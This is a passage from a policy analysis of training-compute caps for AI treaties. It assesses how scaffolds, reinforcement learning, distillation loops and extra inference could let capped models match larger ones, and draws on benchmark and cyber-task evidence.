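Training can also teach a model to do some of what a tool used to do for it. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained a model on questions about images and let it use visual tools. The advantage from the tools peaked early in training at 6.4 points and then fell to 3.6, while the model's overall score kept rising. The paper suggests that the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself. This is one narrow experiment, but it fits the shrinking effect of scaffolds on software repairs.

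### What the ARC-AGI-3 result measures

The largest recent gap between two scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the test's maker, ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

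The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. On the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

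It is tempting to convert Astra's extra 37.2 points into training compute, but the conversion needs scores from plain models whose training compute is known, and ARC Prize gives no such figures. Suppose someone used GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, as the smaller model. Astra scored 54.9 points more than Sol on that harness. If Astra had taken ten times as much compute to train, the adapter's gain would be

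*10^(37.2/54.9) ≈ 5*

If Astra had taken twice as much compute, the gain would be 1.6, and if it had taken a hundred times as much, the gain would be 23. The estimated gain depends almost entirely on this invented ratio, and the two models surely differ in more than compute.

The shape of the score curve is another obstacle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, so the curve is almost flat at the bottom. At the top, once a system scores 99.9%, the benchmark can't distinguish a slightly better system from a vastly better one.

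The comparison also uses the wrong baseline. A compute-equivalent gain measures what an enhancement adds to an ordinary model, but ChatGPT already retains its reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Standard harness removes these features so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The adapter mostly restores the conditions Astra's developer designed it for.

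The gap does show how badly a test can underestimate a system. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter. That is 34 points above its best Standard score, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A regulator who used only the Standard harness would have seen a much weaker player than the one OpenAI's customers could use.

### Whether the gains keep growing

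Most of the evidence points to a large first gain and much smaller later ones. METR's GPT-4 experiment followed this pattern, and so did chain of thought, which added a lot to models that had never learned to reason step by step. Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques, such as taking a majority vote, might be "one time gains", because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They expected tools, fine-tuning data and agent scaffolds to keep improving. Later results support this expectation for scaffolds on open-ended work, but less so on software repairs.

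However, nearly all of these measurements compare different models at about the same time, while a cap has to allow for how much a model of fixed training compute improves as people find better ways to use it. Even if scaffolds add less to each new model, the gain they give an old model could still grow every year.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that various AI models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, whose parameters stayed fixed. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose by about 17 points when it wrote its own scaffold, and much further with scaffolds written by stronger models. This suggests that an old model can keep improving as long as stronger models are available to write software for it. A treaty that left today's strongest models in use would still allow this improvement, though it would presumably level off once the old model had the best scaffold it could follow.

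Cheap enhancements alone therefore seem to produce some growth each year, but less than tenfold. The evidence is good enough to justify a generous one-time allowance, but nobody has measured the yearly rate well enough to write it into a treaty. Testers could settle the question fairly cheaply by taking a model with public parameters, applying the best fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds from each year since its release, and giving it the same tasks and inference budget every time.

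## How much reinforcement learning and distillation add, and what they cost

Unlike scaffolds and prompts, reinforcement learning and distillation change a model's parameters, and developers increasingly use a model's own reasoning as the training material. A cap that counts all training covers both methods, but how much it restricts them depends on how much compute they need. The cap leaves little room for reinforcement learning if it needs as much compute as pre-training, but if a few percent extra brings most of the gain, developers can use it and stay within the law.

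### How a model learns from its own attempts

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the process in detail. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) to train models, mainly on mathematics problems. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, using up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt.
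2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a score.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the same problem. An attempt that succeeded where most failed gets a large positive weight, and a failed attempt gets a negative one.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model starts the next cycle.

If the model solves a problem on every attempt or on none, all 16 scores equal the average, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the update. They also remove a problem from training once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

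One cycle of reinforcement learning can produce 11 million tokens of text to get 768 scores. Writing those tokens is ordinary inference, and it probably takes most of the chips' time, because chips run much further below their peak speed when they write text one token at a time than when they process finished text. People often describe reinforcement learning as mostly inference, but inference need not make up most of the operations. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Inference is therefore only a quarter of the total if the developer learns once from every token, and more than half if the developer discards over two-thirds of what the model writes. In either case, a treaty that counted only the parameter updates would miss at least a quarter of the operations.

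### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ruiloba Portilla and others, 2025) estimates that reasoning training improves performance as much as about 10 times more training compute would on three tests: GPQA, the MATH competition problems, and a mock version of AIME, a harder mathematics contest. Epoch AI based the estimate on published scores and compute estimates and trained no models for it.

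Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. It used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. This gave a gain of about 9 times on GPQA. The other estimates came from the two mathematics tests, from o3, and from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI treated as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. They ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

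This gain combines better training with longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the two, and found that they contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, if the total gain is 10, each contributes a factor of about 3.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), uses the same data but attributes more of the gain to inference. He finds that Claude 3.7 was only slightly better than its predecessor at an equal number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the training had taught it to use productively. The two readings are closer than they seem, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Some of what Epoch AI attributes to training therefore comes from longer answers.

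Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points, some models may have seen the test questions during training, and nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how Claude 3.7 differs from Claude 3.5. The curve also doesn't account for improvements in pre-training methods, and this omission could make the gain look too small.

The measured gain also depends on the test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7's gain was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA. On about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and scores for creative writing hardly changed. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer. A negotiator who applied the factor of 10 to every ability would probably overstate the average gain and understate the gain in mathematics.

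### What developers have spent

The early reasoning models needed little extra compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 made by reinforcement learning alone, with 100,000 hours of time on Nvidia H800 chips. Khatri and colleagues give this as 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. If pre-training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-V3, the reinforcement learning took about

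*0.0375 × 3 × 10^24 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP*

This is almost exactly MIRI's limit on post-training. But the calculation assumes that the chips ran equally efficiently in both stages. If they ran slower while the model was writing attempts, the actual number of operations was lower, and the run might have been within the limit.

OpenAI has not published training compute totals for its reasoning models. Its charts indicate that o3 received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. Ord supposes, as an illustration, that this raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Under that assumption, 9% more training compute would have improved performance as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens on every task.

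Developers can only get such a bargain while reinforcement learning is a small part of the total. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning had drawn level with pre-training. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP and notes that the model did not seem much better for it. From that point, ten times more reinforcement learning would raise total training compute by a factor of

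*(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5*

A cap would prevent this step for any developer already near the limit.

GPT-5 is a more awkward case for a cap, because it was better than its predecessor on many tasks and probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. New reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

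OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not because post-training a larger model takes more time, trial runs and data, and rivals were close behind. A cap set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, although GPT-5 was stronger on tasks such as coding. The cap would also have missed much of the compute behind GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went to experiments.

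Epoch AI did not expect developers to be able to rely on scaling up post-training for long. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning would soon take up a large part of the total compute budget, and the growth could not continue for much more than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

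### Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying

Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the returns are poor. It starts with how little a model can learn from each token. In pre-training, the model learns a little from every token because it predicts the token and then sees the right answer. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that a model learns about 3 bits per token once it can already guess most of the text. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 has around 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and saw about 10^13 tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

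Reinforcement learning gives the model one score at the end of each attempt. If the score is pass or fail and the chance of passing is *p*, the information in it is

*−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and about 0.47 when it passes 90% of the time. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task of a million tokens yields at most a millionth of a bit. Ord puts the loss, compared with pre-training, at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

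Ord treats these numbers as upper limits. A model may not learn everything it could from either kind of training, developers can give partial credit, and learning how to complete a task may be worth more than learning the wording of a forum comment. The success of reasoning models suggests that these qualifications matter a great deal. He guesses that reinforcement learning teaches a few skills deeply and improves others little, much as DeepMind's early game-playing systems mastered one game and often got worse at others.

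His later essay estimates the returns from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME problems, using 100 times more inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the full rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more. The curve for o3 fits this, with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26% to 88%. Older estimates equate a hundredfold increase in pre-training with a thousandfold increase in inference, which implies that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to match. Multiplying reinforcement learning by *x* then gives the same gain as multiplying pre-training by the cube root of *x*, so ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about 2.2 times more pre-training.

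Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to infer from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. It adds that better algorithms can steepen the curve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though on much smaller models than o1. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 was even more optimistic, claiming that tripling post-training had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

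The two views lead to different advice about a separate post-training limit. The table compares ways a developer could divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, assuming that the gains from the two multiply. The best split in each column is set to 100%. The middle column uses Ord's cube-root rule, and the last column assumes that scaling up reinforcement learning by a given factor is worth as much as scaling up pre-training by the same factor.

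| Share of budget spent on reinforcement learning | Effective compute, with Ord's returns | Effective compute, with equal returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 4% |
| 5% | 74% | 19% |
| 10% | 88% | 36% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 84% | 100% |

MIRI's draft would limit post-training to about a tenth of total compute if the lower limit also applied to new models. With Ord's returns, a developer would then achieve only 12% less than with the best split, so the extra limit hardly matters for new models. With equal returns, the developer would achieve almost two-thirds less. Neither assumption about returns can hold over the whole range, but the table shows that under a cap on total compute, developers gain less from choosing the best split when the returns to reinforcement learning are low.

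### Whether pre-training sets a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that a model's pass rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

*R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)*

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the next 50,000. If this pattern holds generally, reinforcement learning on one model eventually stops helping, however much compute a treaty allows.

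The ceiling depends on the method and on the model. Some training recipes levelled off well below others. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and it needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to pass the best result of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports that larger models learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after pre-training predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, and does so more closely as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. These results support Heim and Koessler's view that a limit on pre-training also restricts what later stages can add.

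The ceiling is less certain outside these experiments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Meta that training scores for its Muse Spark model kept rising by a steady amount each time reinforcement learning was multiplied by the same factor. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code, then extended both runs to nearly twice the compute. Scores kept rising steadily in the mathematics run but began to level off in the run that included code. Over the range they used for fitting, the S-shaped curve and the steady rise were almost impossible to tell apart. A developer could therefore see much the same curve whether it was near a ceiling or far from one.

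Cheng and colleagues also tested Ord's idea that the gains are narrow. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics scores. On many unrelated tests, however, the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions after identical training, so a gain on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how the rest of the model has changed.

They then gave the trained and untrained models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained model was usually better on its first attempt, but in mathematics it often solved fewer problems in total than the untrained model. On those problems, reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more likely to use methods it could already produce. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In a separate comparison of solutions, about 13% of the trained model's answers used an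 approach missing from 16 attempts by the untrained model, although more attempts might have produced it.

### Distillation in a loop

Besides training a small model on a larger one's answers, a developer can distil a model into its own successor. In this method, called iterated distillation and amplification, the developer gives the model far more inference than usual so that it performs above its normal level. The developer then trains a new version to reach that level without the extra inference, and repeats the process with the new version.

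AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way in 2017. It began with a random network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times before each move, and so played much better than the network alone. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to imitate the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then made the search stronger in the next round. After 29 million games, which implies more than a thousand rounds, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

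Without search, the final network still had an Elo rating of 3,055, which Ord describes as professional-level play. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the same network with search would be favoured by more than 200,000 to one over the network alone. Distillation had stored much of the search in the network, but most of the playing strength still depended on inference during the game.

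For a language model, long reasoning would replace the search. Ord warned in October 2025 that the loop might level off quickly, need a larger model at every step, or work only in subjects, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. He also noted that nobody had seen a laboratory use it successfully for language models.

Some developers seem to have completed at least part of the loop. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to write training data for o3. DeepSeek is a clearer case. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1, which it had built on the older V2.5. DeepSeek then trained the released R1 from V3. This is close to one full round, but V3 also had extensive new pre-training, so nobody can tell how much the loop contributed.

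*Search-E1* (2026) describes a small version of the loop, which teaches a model to answer questions with a search engine. It alternates reinforcement learning with training on the model's own successful behaviour, and it can repeat both stages over several rounds without an outside teacher. The task is narrow, and the improvement in each round comes from reinforcement learning, whereas Ord imagined it coming from much longer reasoning. *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the name "Distillation and Amplification" for a simpler, one-way process in which a larger DeepSeek model supplies 5 million examples to a smaller one.

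There are reasons to expect a loop to slow down. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Gemma and a smaller Qwen model, on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model got better on some tests and worse on others. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the student resembles its teacher, which would favour a model that learns from itself. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that below a certain size no amount of distillation is likely to produce a capable general agent.

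### Indirect signs that loops are getting cheaper

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such loops in public data. One trend he found is that developers are building smaller models and training them on more text. Relative to the size that would give the lowest loss for their training compute, models have shrunk by about 42% a year. Smaller models cost less to run, which would help a developer produce large amounts of reasoning for training. It would also help a developer serve millions of customers, so the trend is weak evidence of a loop.

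He also found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year. This estimate depends heavily on the method. Weighting the estimates by their precision gives a factor of 32,000, mostly because o1 was unusually expensive, and leaving out the performance level that o1 distorts gives 27. Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed capability is much lower, roughly 5 to 10 a year. In one of its examples, reaching 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost.

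These are falls in price, but a cap limits the number of operations. Cheaper chips lower only the price, whereas smaller models and shorter reasoning lower both. The compute needed to write a good training set is therefore probably falling by less than a factor of 73 a year, though nobody has measured it. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for a self-improving loop are in place, but that his data cannot show whether any company is running one.

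### What each way of counting would catch

A cap that counts all post-training would stop developers from adding reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4 to a model already near the limit. It would barely restrict the first stage of reinforcement learning, which uses little compute. A developer who reserved 4% of the compute budget for reinforcement learning, about the proportion that DeepSeek used, could get most of what o1 gained over GPT-4o. The parties would have to lower the cap to account for that gain.

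The number of distillation rounds a developer can run under a cap depends on whether the treaty counts the compute used to generate the training data. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP over a model's lifetime, and a developer spends half of it on pre-training a model with 50 billion parameters. In each round, the model generates a trillion tokens of reasoning, which takes 10^23 FLOP, and the developer trains it on the best tenth, which takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. After pre-training, 16 rounds fit under the cap if only training counts, but only three fit if generation counts too.

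Counting the compute used to generate training text helps less as inference becomes more efficient. If reasoning of the same quality took a tenth of the operations, each round would use 4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, and the treaty would allow 12 rounds. A developer could also restart the count by training a new model in every round, unless the treaty had a rule about teacher models.

The European Commission's rules already count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but, as Ord notes, the EU oversees only models that reach its market. A cap on training compute would also apply to a company that repeatedly generated data with an in-house model and trained on it, provided that inspectors counted the compute used for both steps.

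## How far extra inference can replace training

Distillation ends in a training run, which inspectors can look for, but a cap on training doesn't restrict running a legal model for longer on each task. How much this weakens the cap depends on how much extra inference makes up for a given amount of missing training, and on how soon further inference stops helping.

### Curves of equal capability

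Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both use estimates from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). On a chart of a model's training compute against the compute it uses for a single answer, the combinations that get the same score form a roughly L-shaped line. Around the bend, a developer can save training compute by using more inference compute. Beyond the bend, even a huge increase in inference compute saves hardly any training compute.

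For the models of 2023, they expected these exchange rates:

- On most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Tasks that depend on specific facts are an exception.
- On tasks that break down into steps, 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace a hundredfold increase.
- On tasks where a program can cheaply check each answer, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

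In the board game Hex, the rate at which search could replace training changed with skill. Villalobos and Atkinson tested networks of different sizes and varied how many positions each one searched before moving. Weak players needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training, while strong players needed about 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less training. Close to perfect play, search and training could no longer be traded, because larger networks also needed a lot of search to reach that level.

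They had much less evidence on reasoning in language models. They found too little data to measure chain of thought, the closest of the techniques they considered to how reasoning models work now.

Some techniques do the opposite, using more training compute so that a model takes less compute to run. One is the now common practice of training smaller models on more text. Under a cap, developers could reverse this and train larger models on less text. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, that could cut training compute by a factor of up to about 16, and the resulting model would take about five times as much compute to run.

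Savings from different techniques sometimes add up, as they did in Hex, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected most of them to overlap. They thought combining techniques might replace a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute, and did not expect any trade to replace more than a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also describes the trade as working only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

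### What 10,000 times more inference would buy

Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model matching a 10^27 one requires 10,000 times more inference. His Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb for such cases, counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten:

*effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference*

A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four OOMs, so the model's effective training compute is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The factor of 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from Villalobos and Atkinson and from earlier research on board games.

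The rule assumes that an exchange rate between training and inference found near the bend of the L-shaped tradeoff curve holds over four orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson expect inference to replace less training than that. They expect a thousandfold saving in training compute only where answers are easy to check, and even there it takes about 100,000 times more inference compute.

Their comparisons also start from a different place. They often measure the extra inference against a larger model, which already uses more compute for each answer. In an example based on AlphaCode, the small model uses about 30 times more inference than a plain model with ten times its training compute. But it uses about 1,000 times more than it would ordinarily use itself, and its own ordinary use is where Ord starts. At AlphaCode's rate, 10,000 times more inference would be worth only

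*10^(4/3) ≈ 22*

times more training.

Ord accepts that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can pass. In the Forethought essay, he says a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more inference might waste most of it. But he thinks developers are quickly raising these plateaus through research and engineering, and he expects them to continue.

### Evidence from public test scores

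Ruiloba Portilla checked the trade against models people use. He matched published test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four tests were GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME contest, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

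In every half-year he examined, the averages for the models released then rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests the number of tokens used to reach the best score grew over time. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

His plateaus are weaker evidence than they look, because each point on the curve averages different models. A reasoning model largely determines its own output length, and an unusually long output may be a sign that the model does poorly on the questions. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone gave one good model a larger budget.

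To estimate the exchange rate, Ruiloba Portilla looked at which models scored 70% on GPQA. Models with about 10^25 FLOP of training reached that score with 111,300 tokens, and models with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 OOMs more inference for one OOM less training, and repeats the figure in his summary and conclusions. But his own token counts give

*log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) ≈ 1.16*

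OOMs. The smaller models needed about 14 times as many tokens, whereas 1.4 OOMs would mean 25 times as many.

The correction makes inference a better substitute for training than he says. At 1.4 OOMs, 10,000 times more inference is worth

*10^(4/1.4) ≈ 700*

times more training, and at 1.16 OOMs it is worth about 2,800 times more. Ord's illustration assumes 1,000 times, which falls between the two. So the two men roughly agree about the exchange rate and differ mainly over where the returns stop. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make a four-OOM trade unlikely, though he would still have regulators allow for some gain when they choose a threshold.

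Both 1.4 and 1.16 are quite uncertain. Each of his training-compute bands covers a factor of about three, so two bands nominally ten times apart could contain models whose compute differs by anything from 3 to 30 times. On the long-document test, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens, a rate of 1. He also counted tokens, not operations. Smaller models usually use fewer operations per token, so the difference in inference compute is probably smaller than the difference in tokens.

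His cleanest comparison is between two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller one took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger one about 4.9 × 10^24, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the smaller model and ban the larger. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

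Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more from long reasoning when the problems are hard. If so, extra inference would widen the gap between legal and banned models on the tasks that worry governments most. But he compared only one pair of models, and he calculated each model's gain on a test from only two settings of reasoning effort, with no margin of error.

Governments adopt a cap to keep certain abilities out of reach. A legal model that reaches those abilities with 14 times as many tokens still defeats that purpose, even though the larger model does better at an equal budget.

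### Long reasoning and many attempts

Ord's main evidence that developers can push plateaus back is OpenAI's o3. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The cheapest reasoning models scored between 8% and 13%, o1 between 25% and 32%, and o3 between 76% and 88%.

Those scores come from different models, and o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1, so the chart doesn't show what 10,000 times more inference does for a single model. The 12 points between o3's lowest and highest scores are a better guide to the effect of inference alone, and gaining them took a lot of compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle, which he said his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes. If Aguirre's upper estimate of 10^22 FLOP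 per puzzle is right, a hundred puzzles would take as much compute as a training run at a 10^24 cap.

Ruiloba Portilla's data leave out another way to use inference, which is to run a model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

*1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%*

and after 5,000 attempts it is above 99%. A user who can test each answer automatically will then have a solution. A user who cannot test them has thousands of answers and no way to tell which one is right.

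Villalobos and Atkinson found that AlphaCode's score kept rising with the number of attempts when a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. When the system could submit only ten answers after filtering, the score levelled off, and extra inference could replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute.

They have low confidence in their estimate that a million times more inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training, which depends on extending the AlphaCode curve over twice the range they fitted. On an easier mathematics test, scores levelled off even with unlimited attempts. They also expect few economically important tasks to have results that are so easy to check, but give hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. An attempted break-in either works or fails, so hacking is a natural place to look for gains from very large inference budgets.

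### Token budgets for agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of this testing. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with the security company Irregular, in which AI agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained much less from the larger budgets.

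The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. This pattern has no plateau, but each further gain takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the same trend continued, it would need 5 billion tokens to reach about 66%. At the budgets AISI tested, though, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

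It is less clear whether other kinds of work benefit as much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic large budgets on five tests outside cybersecurity. They let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it so that the model could continue. The last column of the table divides the average gain by the number of OOMs between the usual budget and the largest one.

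| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
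| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of extra inference, because the largest budget was only about a third above the top of the usual range and all six models were still improving at that budget. Scores on the medical test did level off early. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, since McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models.

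A problem counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so the scores assume that somebody can recognise the right answer. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points without it. On the same benchmark, ten shorter attempts scored 61%, compared with 42% for one long attempt using the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the same split added only about three points. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens because they could make better use of a single long attempt.

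Short questions may be the wrong tests for finding where returns to extra inference stop. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The four tests that Ruiloba Portilla used consist mostly of questions that models can answer in one go, so a plateau on them is weak evidence about tasks that would take a skilled person a week.

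AISI also measured how the token budget changes a model's time horizon on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. At the smaller budget, the horizon of leading models had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so twenty times more inference gave about the same gain as roughly a year of progress on these tasks. Better training methods and larger training runs both contributed to that progress, so the year can't be converted into a number of FLOP.

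The tests also contain evidence against Ord. The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had compared seven models on it and on a shorter attack scenario, and reported no plateau as token budgets grew. But with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus in two of the five models they considered. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older, levelled off much lower, so more tokens did not bring it up to Mythos Preview's level. McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability.

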